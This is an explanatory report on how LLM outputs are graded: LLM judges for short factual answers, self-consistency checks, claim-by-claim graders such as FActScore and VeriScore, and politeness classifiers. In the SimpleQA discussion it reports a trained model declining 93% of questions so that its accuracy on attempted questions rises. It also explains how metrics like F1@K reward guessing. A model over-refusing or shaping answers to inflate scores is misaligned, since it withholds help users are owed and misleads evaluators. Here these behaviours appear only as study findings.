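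Graders also need a rule for how precise a numerical answer must be. A grading prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the judge examples in which 115k and 124k are correct but 113k and 100k are not. These examples are consistent with a reference answer of 120k and rounding to the nearest ten thousand. A judge that only checks whether two numbers are close would probably accept 113k too.

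Hedged and incomplete answers cause more trouble, because the prompts themselves differ:

- The prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* tells the judge to mark a wrong answer incorrect even if it begins with "I'm not sure, I think" or similar words.
- *Cortex* (2026) describes its "not attempted" grade as covering uncertainty and answers that are not specific enough. But its prompt lists "incomplete" answers under "incorrect", so a judge could defend either grade for "in the 1930s" when the reference is 1932.
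- *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) counts an answer as not attempted if it leaves out part of the reference without contradicting it.

These choices affect the score. SimpleQA reports the share of all questions answered correctly, q, and the share correct among attempted questions, q/a, where a is the share attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2q / (1 + a). Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and 500 wrong, and declines to answer 100. It is then right on 44% of its attempts and has an F-score of 0.42. If the judge moves 100 hedged wrong answers to "not attempted", those figures rise to 50% and 0.44, although the model's answers haven't changed.

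A failed grading run can have a similar effect. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, a question counts as not attempted whenever the judge fails to return a valid grade.

Accuracy on attempted questions can mislead even when every grade is right. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 500 SimpleQA questions before and after training with KnowRL, a method meant to improve factuality. After training, the model declined 93.0% of the questions, up from 10.2%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy on attempted questions still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%.

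### A second judge on the same answers

Amatya and colleagues also tested how much the grades depend on the judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with KnowRL and four other factuality methods. GPT-4o then graded the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and to all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions. When they regraded the same answers with the open model gpt-oss-120b, up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed.

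| Training method | TruthfulQA accuracy, GPT-4o | TruthfulQA accuracy, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 45.9% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 18.6% |

Accuracy rose by only 2 to 6 points, far less than a third, so many changes must have cancelled out or moved answers between "incorrect" and "not attempted". The large losses from FactGRPO and FAITH appear under both judges, so that conclusion is fairly safe. The order of the two best methods depends on the judge, with FactAlign leading under GPT-4o and FLAME under gpt-oss-120b.

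The study has no human labels for these short answers, so it doesn't show which judge was right. But if each answer has one correct grade, at least one judge is wrong wherever they differ. Where a third of the labels changed, one judge must have been wrong on at least a sixth of the answers. The comparison of accuracies also leaves out up to 58 TruthfulQA answers per model that gpt-oss-120b failed to grade.

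On SimpleQA, switching judges changed accuracy by half a point or less, partly because the untrained model declined 81% of the questions, which left few answers for the judges to disagree on. But the judges also nearly agreed on the FAITH model, which answered every question and scored 4.9% under one and 4.8% under the other. SimpleQA's brief, unambiguous references are probably easier to grade against than answers about misconceptions, which often need a sentence or two of explanation.

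### Other models' answers in the judge's prompt

In systems where several models discuss a question, a judge may receive the discussion along with the final answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, measured how this affects the judge's ratings. A model answered a question, read six answers attributed to named people, and answered again. Judges then rated the revised answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once with the six answers in the prompt and once without. The revised answer was the same both times, so any systematic difference in ratings came from the judge.

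Six language models rated answers to TruthfulQA questions, and six people's answers affected their ratings differently. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. In Guerra and colleagues' statistical model, six correct answers multiplied Mistral-7B's odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9, and six wrong answers divided them by the same factor. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini showed the reverse pattern, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. The reverse pattern may occur because an answer seems weaker next to six correct ones, but the experiment did not test this.

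The discussion also changes the answers themselves. On TruthfulQA, a classifier estimated the probability that the revised answer supported a particular wrong claim. The average was 14.2% without other people's answers and 32.6% after six wrong ones. An evaluator who compares two such systems therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether the answers got worse or the judge reacted to the discussion. Guerra and colleagues recommend rating each answer with and without the discussion and reporting each judge's ratings separately.

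They also tested whether the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones, using answers of known correctness from three benchmarks. The four open-weight judges did this much better when the prompt included the reference answer.

| | Without the reference | With the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Share of correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

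The last figure probably overstates how well the judges perform. The correct answers in this test were the benchmark's own, so the judge was comparing the reference with itself. Real answers differ from the reference in wording and level of detail, and reference-based judges make most of the mistakes described above when answers differ in these ways. The result without a reference is more informative, because it shows that these small judges often fail to recognise a correct answer when they have only their own knowledge to rely on.

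### Agreement among a model's own answers

Without a source or reference, a developer can still check whether a model's repeated answers agree. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning rather than wording, so "Paris" and "It's the city of Paris" count as the same answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes calculating it by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups.

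An entailment classifier groups the answers, putting two together if each entails the other. *HalluScan* (2026) defines the entropy as H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a developer asks ten times when a mayor took office. If five answers mean 2014, three mean 2016 and two mean 2018, H is 1.03. If all ten mean 2014, H is 0, and if all ten differ, it is ln 10, or 2.30. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes another version, which weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that such probabilities can shift a lot when the model changes slightly.

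The classifier's errors also affect the entropy. A false entailment can put conflicting answers into one group, which lowers H. A missed paraphrase splits a group, which raises H. Even a perfect classifier would separate "in 2014" from "in May 2014", because the first does not entail the second. If half the answers gave the month and half did not, H would be 0.69 even though the dates did not conflict.

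A stable misconception can produce low entropy, which *HalluScan* takes as a sign of factual grounding. If a model has learned that swallowed gum stays in the body for years, it may give that answer ten times in ten different wordings. The classifier correctly groups them, H is 0, and the false answer passes. More samples would not help because, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes, the score depends only on the model's own distribution of answers and contains no separate information about the world.

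*Reliability Scales Inversely* adapts the method to single claims. It samples 25 new responses, has a classifier decide whether each one entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the claim, and computes the entropy across those three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 responses entail the claim or all 25 contradict it, so a user also needs to check which group the responses fall into.

Checking whether answers agree can still help flag errors. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compares its own method of estimating whether an answer is correct with three others. Its method puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question and measures how much the answers change. For a question about a singer's 2019 record, the sentence was "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each method,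 averaged over 16 models. A score of 0.5 means the method is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

| Method | SVAMP (arithmetic) | SimpleQA | High-school statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 0.861 | 0.792 | 0.577 |
| Reword the question | 0.841 | 0.773 | 0.547 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.597 |
| Ask the model how confident it is | 0.532 | 0.490 | 0.496 |

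Rewording the question did slightly worse than repeating it on all six benchmarks in the study, perhaps because a paraphrase can change the question's meaning. Even when the agreement rate ranks answers well, it isn't the probability that an answer is correct. On SimpleQA, the agreement rate from repeated questions differed from the actual accuracy by 39 percentage points on average. Wu and colleagues' method reduced this gap to 17 points, but it also compares a model's answers only with each other.

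Asking related questions can reveal errors that repeating the same question would miss. A model may say that Ortiz succeeded Chen as mayor and then, when asked who held the office before Ortiz, answer "Patel". At least one of these answers must be wrong, and a grader can tell this without a reference. If the model had answered "Chen" to the second question, its answers would be consistent, but both could still be wrong.

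## Checking long answers claim by claim

Comparing an answer with a reference works well when the answer is a name or a date, but a biography contains dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, and no reference lists every fact it could include. Even a single sentence often contains too many facts to judge as a whole. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. They therefore split the text into claims, checked each one against retrieved evidence and reported the share that the evidence supported. Most later graders of long answers use the same method.

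### From an answer to a score

Suppose someone asks a model about Elena Ortiz, an invented mayor, and it answers: "Elena Ortiz, a former engineer, became mayor in 2014. She doubled the road budget and opened the city's first tram line. Trams run on electricity." A claim-by-claim grader works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims, here five.
2. It makes each claim understandable alone, for example by replacing "She" with "Elena Ortiz".
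3. The grader retrieves evidence for each claim from Wikipedia or a web search.
4. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. The grader combines the verdicts into a score.

| Claim | True? | What the retrieved evidence says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena Ortiz was an engineer. | yes | the same | supported |
| Elena Ortiz became mayor in 2014. | yes | the same | supported |
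| Elena Ortiz doubled the road budget. | no | the budget rose by a third | unsupported |
| Elena Ortiz opened the city's first tram line. | yes | nothing about who opened it | unsupported |
| Trams run on electricity. | yes | the same | supported |

The three best-known graders of this kind differ at almost every step. FActScore grades biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the method to other topics in 2024 by using Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) then limited the check to claims that a search could plausibly confirm or refute.

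| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | every fact | every fact, then a relevance check removes some | one event or state per claim, no opinions, advice or fiction |
| Make them understandable alone | no | separate rewriting step | during extraction, using neighbouring sentences |
| Retrieve evidence | Wikipedia passages | Google results from repeated queries | up to ten Google results, with the claim as the query |
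| Combine verdicts | precision | precision and recall | precision and recall |

If the grader accepts S of T claims, precision P is S/T. Precision alone favours short answers, since a model that states only one safe fact will score 1. SAFE and VeriScore also compute recall R as min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims needed for a recall of 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0. Precision and recall here describe the answer, not the accuracy of the grader.

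For the answer about Ortiz, S is 3 and T is 5, so precision is 0.6. With K = 4, recall is 0.75 and F1@4 is 0.67. But four of the five claims are true. If the search had found a page about the tram opening, precision would have been 0.8 and F1@4 0.89.

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published tests of how much each step affects the score. They used VeriScore to grade long answers from the untrained Llama model and the five trained versions whose short answers they had also tested. The prompts were about 490 biography requests and the Alpaca-Fact set of about 250 other factual questions and instructions.

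### Errors in the list of claims

FActScore's extractor leaves pronouns in place. Song and colleagues show it extracting "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. SAFE rewrites such claims, but its extractor also produced "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". It split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so that sentence counted four times in the score.

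Song and colleagues asked three raters to compare the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts. The raters preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of their 360 judgments. However, Song and colleagues had told them to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to minimize. They also left out SAFE's relevance check to save money. That check might have removed some of the trivial claims, though they say elsewhere that it removes verifiable claims too.

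VeriScore's own lists contain similar errors. Amatya and colleagues found that it extracted bare song titles from a singer's biography and marked them as supported. In another biography, it counted near-identical claims that a woman was a community leader and an activist as separate successes.

The list of extracted claims also changes from run to run. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them. They also scored one model twice on 64 prompts with a SAFE-style grader, and the two F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points. A gain of one or two points on a small test may therefore be noise. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes the variation between prompts but not the variation in extraction.

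### When the search finds nothing

VeriScore accepts a claim only if the search results support every part of it. It marks all other claims as unsupported, whether the results contradict them or just don't mention them. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims from model responses against search results:

| Annotators' label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
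| Part of the claim neither supported nor contradicted | 128 | 40% |
| Results conflict | 7 | 2.2% |

The evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims that VeriScore's rule would mark as unsupported. Song and colleagues merged the last three categories because contradictions were rare. A VeriScore precision of 55% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false, since for most of those claims the search didn't show whether they were true or false.

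One reason to count such claims as errors anyway is that web pages rarely deny the details a model invents, so a grader that penalised only contradictions would accept most inventions. Min and colleagues' annotators rejected the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the film *Cleopatra* because neither Wikipedia page mentions the other. Rejecting unsupported claims works if the source is nearly complete, as a list of film credits may be, but it works badly for the mayor's tram line, which may have been reported only in a local newspaper.

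Complex claims are especially likely to fail verification. VeriScore uses only the titles and short excerpts that Google returns, not the full pages. Song and colleagues describe a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, so VeriScore rejected the claim. Someone could have confirmed it by finding a dated record of a stuffed tiger, but that requires reading documents and comparing dates.

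Huang and colleagues measured the effect on AI-written research reports in *DeepFact*, their benchmark of sentences checked by specialists. All four graders in the table used GPT-4.1. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent adapted to check facts. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own agent, asks follow-up questions about each document it finds.

| Grader | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Accepted sentences that were supported |
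|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

About 60% of the sentences were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have been more accurate than VeriScore or SAFE. Both rejected most of the supported sentences and, judging by the figures, also accepted about a fifth of the unsupported ones. GPT-Researcher made the opposite error, accepting roughly three quarters of the unsupported sentences, apparently because it treated a source on the same topic as support. DeepFact-Eval did best and cost $1.16 per sentence. Its score is probably somewhat inflated, because the specialists reviewed its verdicts when they revised the benchmark's labels.

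### Web search or Wikipedia?

The choice of source can matter more than the choice of model. Amatya and colleagues checked their biography claims a second time with the same model as judge, but replaced the web search with the subject's Wikipedia article from 2023. Average precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0% for the untrained model, and by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported, while the web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did.

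The ranking also depended on the evidence source. The versions trained with FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia, though only FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. The web scores of these three models were within 1.3 points of one another, so a small shift was enough to reorder them. KnowRL was about seven points behind the untrained model with web evidence and remained significantly behind with Wikipedia.

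*FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE made very little difference, based on correlations between the two versions' counts of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. But a high correlation shows only that the same responses tend to get high counts under both sources. If Wikipedia supported exactly half as many claims in every response, the correlation for supported claims would still be 1. *FactAlign* also appears to have searched all of Wikipedia, while Amatya and colleagues used one article per person.

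The two results are therefore compatible. When Amatya and colleagues tested the model released with *FactAlign*, it beat its starting model by 2.7 points with web search as the source and by 3.1 points with a large Wikipedia index. Changing the source can change both models' scores while leaving the difference between them nearly the same, so scores from papers that used different sources are not comparable.

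### Errors in judging support

FActScore's automatic version is often said to have an error rate below 2%. That figure is the difference between its overall score and the score from human labels, not the share of wrong verdicts. For example, human annotators found that 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies were supported. A grader that accepted half of them at random would report 50% and have an "error rate" of 7.5%, although its verdicts would give no information about which facts were supported.

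The table shows the share of facts accepted by four of the graders Min and colleagues tried. The combined method accepts a fact only if both LLaMA, a small open model, and a second statistical test accept it.

| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT without evidence | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
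| LLaMA with retrieved passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA with passages, combined method | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

When given no evidence, the ChatGPT grader ranked PerplexityAI last, although human annotators ranked it first. When given evidence, the grader judged individual facts more accurately than the combined method did, but most of its errors were accepting false facts, so its overall scores were too high. The combined method wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts in roughly equal numbers for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so those errors mostly cancelled out, but its overall score for PerplexityAI was almost ten points too low. As with the choice of threshold, the best grader therefore depends on whether a developer wants to correct individual claims or needs only an average.

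Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore's verdicts on single claims. They drew 300 claims, 50 from each of their six models, half accepted by VeriScore and half rejected. Two authors labelled the claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. For each claim, they read the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, then judged whether the results supported the claim. They could also call the evidence inconclusive, which counted as unsupported.

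Both annotators thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims. On the 261 claims that both labelled for web support, they agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50, so interpretations can differ considerably even when everyone reads the same evidence. VeriScore matched the annotators' label on 84% of the 203 claims on which they agreed. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

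These shares imply that the annotators found about 146 of the 203 claims supported, and that VeriScore wrongly rejected about 28 of those (19%). It wrongly accepted about 4 of the other 57 (7%). Its precision scores are therefore probably too low, as Amatya and colleagues also conclude. For the untrained model, VeriScore accepted 12.0 of 27.6 claims per biography on average, or 43%. If the audit's rates held here, the evidence would support about 17 of the 27.6 claims, or 62%. The estimate is rough because the audit's sample was balanced rather than random and the rates leave out claims on which the annotators disagreed.

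The audit tested whether VeriScore's verdicts matched the search results, not whether the claims were true. If the search had missed the page about the mayor's tram line, the annotators would also have marked the claim unsupported. So some of the claims in the 65% of rejections they confirmed are probably true as well.

### How K changes the score

K is supposed to be the number of claims in a sufficiently detailed answer, but researchers set it in different ways. SAFE bases it on the length people prefer. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses in a domain, which gave a K of 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chat prompts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, instead uses the median number of supported claims. This is normally lower, so the same answers get higher recall. In figures that *HalluLens* cites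 for questions needing long answers, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178.

A median also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues rescored one fixed set of biographies using values of K from different groups of models. Models trained with FAITH give answers of only a few words, so including several of them lowers the median.

| Models used to set K | K | Untrained model | FactGRPO | FAITH |
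|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including five FAITH variants | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Nine | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| One | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score changed by 0.11 although its answers had not changed. The order of the six models stayed the same for every K on these biographies, so K mainly affects comparisons between papers. It can still affect a conclusion within a paper, as when Amatya and colleagues used a K of 23 instead of 20 and FactGRPO's only significant gain over the untrained model disappeared.

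F1@K also rewards guessing. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of acceptance exceeds S/(T + K), half the current score. For an answer that scores 0.40, any claim with more than a 20% chance of acceptance would raise the expected score. Once S reaches K, recall can't rise, and weak guesses lower the score.

Short answers therefore score lower. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5. One averaged 16 sentences per response and scored 56.0, while the other averaged 8.6 and scored 43.5, a difference they attribute to length. Longer answers contain more information, but Min and colleagues found that later facts in a biography are less accurate than earlier ones.

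Average precision also depends on how answers with no extracted claims are scored. VeriScore found no claims in most of FAITH's answers to the Alpaca-Fact prompts, and Amatya and colleagues gave each of these answers a precision of zero, which put FAITH's average at 0.101. Leaving them out would raise the average to 0.781 and make a model that says very little look excellent.

### Supported but irrelevant claims

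Neither precision nor F1@K measures whether claims are relevant to the user's question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but little of it was about Wildes. Similarly, the claim that trams run on electricity raises the score of the answer about Ortiz. Without credit for it, S falls to 2 and precision to 0.4.

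Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. For all the models that wrote long answers, removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. Between 36% and 46% of these models' biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim.

The true effect is probably smaller. In the audit, annotators confirmed 99% of the relevance labels on claims the filter kept but only 55% on claims it removed, so the filter discarded many claims that answered the question. Relevance is also partly subjective, since readers may disagree about whether a fact about a mayor's predecessor is useful background or padding.

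Recall based on K counts any supported claim, so it cannot show whether an answer contains the important facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, instead define ideal recall as the share an answer includes of the correct, relevant facts it should contain. Nobody has a complete list of these facts, so Li and colleagues build a checklist for each question. They sample eight answers from a model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the supported ones after removing duplicates and unimportant facts. An answer about immigration law would score badly on a checklist about Leon Wildes. But the checklist omits any fact missing from all eight answers, however important.

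### True claims that mislead together

An answer can be misleading even if every claim in it is true and relevant. Suppose a model writes: "Elena Ortiz accepted a donation from a builder in March. In April, the city gave his company the road contract." Both statements are true, but the model leaves out that Ortiz returned the donation the next day and that an independent board awarded the contract. Most readers would infer a bribe. A grader that checks the two claims separately finds evidence for both and gives the answer a precision of 1.

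Mixing up two people has a similar effect. If another Elena Ortiz was convicted of fraud in 2009, a web search for "Elena Ortiz was convicted of fraud in 2009" finds a page that supports the claim. The grader may then accept a biography that combines this conviction with the mayor's career, even though no such person exists. Checking the claim against a narrower source, the mayor's own Wikipedia article, would probably catch this error.

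FActScore gives every fact equal weight and judges each one separately. Min and colleagues warn that it may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception. They also give a real example of a harmful omission, an accurate short biography of Mary I of England that says she was excluded from the line of succession and became queen, but not how she returned to the line. They treat this as a failure of recall, but the omission also makes it hard to understand how she came to the throne.

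The connection between two facts can also be wrong. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A grader could split this into one claim about the victory and another about the reputation, find evidence for both, and never check whether the victory solidified the reputation. Keeping the sentence whole preserves the connection, but VeriScore is more likely to reject long claims because search results rarely confirm every part. In Song and colleagues' study of 320 claims, missing evidence for such connections was one reason annotators couldn't reach a verdict.

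Some of the errors that Huang and colleagues planted in research-report sentences for *DeepFact* were of this kind, merging distinct facts into a misleading claim. The specialists' low accuracy when they worked alone is for all error types together, including invented references and reversed causes, so it doesn't show how hard merged facts are to detect. The test also covered one sentence at a time, while the story about the builder misleads through two sentences that are each true. To catch that, a grader would have to extract the implied claim, that the donation won the contract, and look for evidence of it.

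## Politeness classifiers

To score tone automatically, developers ask people to rate examples and then train a classifier to predict the ratings. They rely on human ratings because the politeness of a reply, unlike a factual claim, cannot be checked against a source.

### From ratings to a classifier

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) introduced the dataset behind much of the later work. The researchers collected requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. US residents rated nearly 11,000 of these requests on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had sent each one by email. Because some people rate everything harshly, the researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale, then averaged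 the five ratings for each request.

They also listed 20 features that might affect politeness and wrote rules to detect them. The table shows how people rated Wikipedia requests with some of these features. A random sample of requests would have an average politeness score of 0, with 25% of the requests in the politest quarter.

| Feature | Example | Average score | In the politest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
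| Thanks | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 | 78% |
| "Please" inside the sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could you" or "would you" | | 0.47 | 52% |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 | 28% |
| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | −0.27 | 15% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| Stress on facts | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | 13% |

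"Please" can make a request seem more or less polite depending on its position, so a classifier that only counts words will miss this effect. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained one classifier on words alone and another on words plus the listed features, both to separate the politest quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. For comparison, three new people rated each request, and the last column shows how often their average rating fell on the same side as the original label.

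| Trained on | Tested on | Words only | Words and features | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 79.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Wikipedia | 72.2% | 75.4% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange | 74.5% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | 64.2% | 67.5% | 80.9% |

The two classes were the same size, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. On Stack Exchange requests, the better Wikipedia classifier's J fell from 0.68 to 0.35. Part of this drop is because those requests were harder to classify, as even the classifier trained on them reached only 0.56. The researchers recruited and instructed raters in the same way for both websites, so the test measures the effect of changing the text but not the raters. Changing the raters too could reduce accuracy further.

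These figures also leave out the middle half of the requests, which a classifier in use has to score too. People rarely agree on these requests. On Wikipedia, all five raters chose the same side of the scale for 62% of requests in the least polite quarter and 51% in the politest, but for only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters.

### Whose judgement counts as correct?

A politeness label only records how a particular group of people reacted to a text. Annotators disagree about entailment too, but they can point to a sentence in the source and argue about what it implies. If a cook shouts "Plates, now" in a busy kitchen, the other cooks may find it normal, while office workers reading the same words in an email may find them rude. Even if a classifier trained on the office workers' ratings predicted those ratings perfectly, it would be wrong about how the cooks reacted.

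Culture and language can also change whether a phrase counts as polite. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, note that most existing politeness datasets are in English and cover a single style of communication. They also cite an early language-teaching system whose indirect phrasing seemed rude to people in some cultural settings. A classifier that learned from US raters to reward indirectness would rate the same phrasing as polite.

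In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) searched for politeness judgements that language models get wrong, starting from a dataset in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble with polite wording that hid sarcasm, Llama 3.3 70B with facts mixed with condescension, and o3-mini with criticism that was assertive but polite. Because the method deliberately looks for failures, it can't show how common they are. Newer models may also handle these cases better.

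### LLM judges of politeness

Some judges name the politeness strategy in a message instead of scoring how polite it is. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a judge on messages from language models playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly on the other team. A model rewrote 13 messages in each of four styles: blunt, friendly, deferential and hinting. Two researchers labelled the 52 rewrites without knowing the requested style, and they agreed on 43. The judge matched their label on 91% of those 43.

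Li and colleagues then ran the judge on 135 replies from *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025), each written to someone who had asked for an opinion on something like a concert or a presentation. Agreement fell to 70%. The judge recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 hints.

Li and colleagues attribute this to information that the annotators had and the judge lacked. Each scenario in Zhao and Hawkins's study states the speaker's private opinion, from 0 to 3 hearts. "It was interesting" could be mild praise on its own, but it is a veiled criticism if the speaker gave the concert 0 hearts. If Li and colleagues are right, a person who read only the remark would probably miss the criticism too. Researchers could test this by showing the judge the hearts or by hiding them from human annotators.

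However, missed hints account for only about a third of the errors. The judge disagreed with roughly 40 of the 135 labels, and 13 of those were hints. Without any hints in the set, its agreement would still have been only about 77%. Knowing the speaker's opinion may have affected other labels too, but the two tests differ in other ways. The 91% excludes the nine messages the researchers disagreed on, presumably the hardest, and a model wrote most of the remaining ones to fit a particular style. In the second test, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the labels before people checked and corrected them, so some of the disagreement may be between models.

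Li and colleagues then ran the judge three times on each of 1,429 messages from ordinary games and took the majority label. The judge labelled 88% of the messages blunt and 3% hints, and the researchers treat the figure for hints as a minimum. Votes were split on 81 of the 178 messages that it did not label blunt. The conclusion that players were mostly blunt is therefore fairly safe, unless the judge mistook many hints for bluntness, but comparisons among the politer styles are much less reliable.

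Judges can also give too much credit to particular words. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2025) studies a grader that scores explanations of politeness ratings, not politeness itself. A model rates a message from 1 to 5 and explains why. GPT-5-mini then splits the explanation into claims and scores how well each one matches cues that psychologists consider relevant to politeness. Experts who reviewed its verdicts agreed with it about explicit cues such as "thank you" and "please", but found that it often gave too much credit to hedges and modal verbs, as in "I think", "maybe" and "could you". It also gave full marks to a claim that the word "we" conveyed solidarity, although "we" referred to an institution.

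In a separate check of five explanations, trained annotators judged the grader's politeness scores 91% accurate. In the 2013 ratings, requests with hedges were barely more likely than average to be in the politest quarter, which supports the experts' view of hedges. "Could you" and "would you" were much better signs of politeness, so a grader that rewards them will usually be right, but it will be wrong about a rude request such as "Could you try reading the instructions for once?"

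### One classifier as reward and metric

In *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, Niu and Bansal (2018) trained chatbots on film dialogue and used a politeness classifier to make their replies more polite. The classifier was trained on the Wikipedia and Stack Exchange requests. When trained only on the Wikipedia requests, it was 85.0% accurate on Wikipedia and 70.2% accurate on Stack Exchange. Film dialogue differs even more from the classifier's training data.

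The Polite-RL system used the classifier as a reward. The chatbot generated a reply, the classifier returned a probability R that the reply was polite, and training changed the reply's probability in proportion to R − 0.5, so replies that scored above 0.5 became more likely and those that scored below it became less likely. The classifier gave the neutral sentence "they were in a car accident" a score of 0.10, so if the chatbot had generated that sentence, training would have made it less likely.

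Niu and Bansal then used the same classifier to evaluate six systems, alongside their main human evaluation. Four of the six had already used the classifier in some way.

| System | Role of the classifier in building it | Human rating (1 to 5) | Classifier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base chatbot | none | 3.11 | 0.49 |
| Fusion | chose polite text for a second model, which influenced each word | 3.23 | 0.61 |
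| Polite-RL | gave the reward | 3.50 | 0.61 |
| Retrieval | limited the choice to existing replies that scored at least 0.8 | 3.57 | 0.88 |
| Label fine-tuning | scored the training replies | 3.63 | 0.72 |
| Generic-10 | none; people picked ten stock phrases | 3.66 | 0.93 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.827, which is some evidence that the classifier can identify which systems are politer on average. But with only six systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.98. Without the base chatbot, the correlation falls to 0.70.

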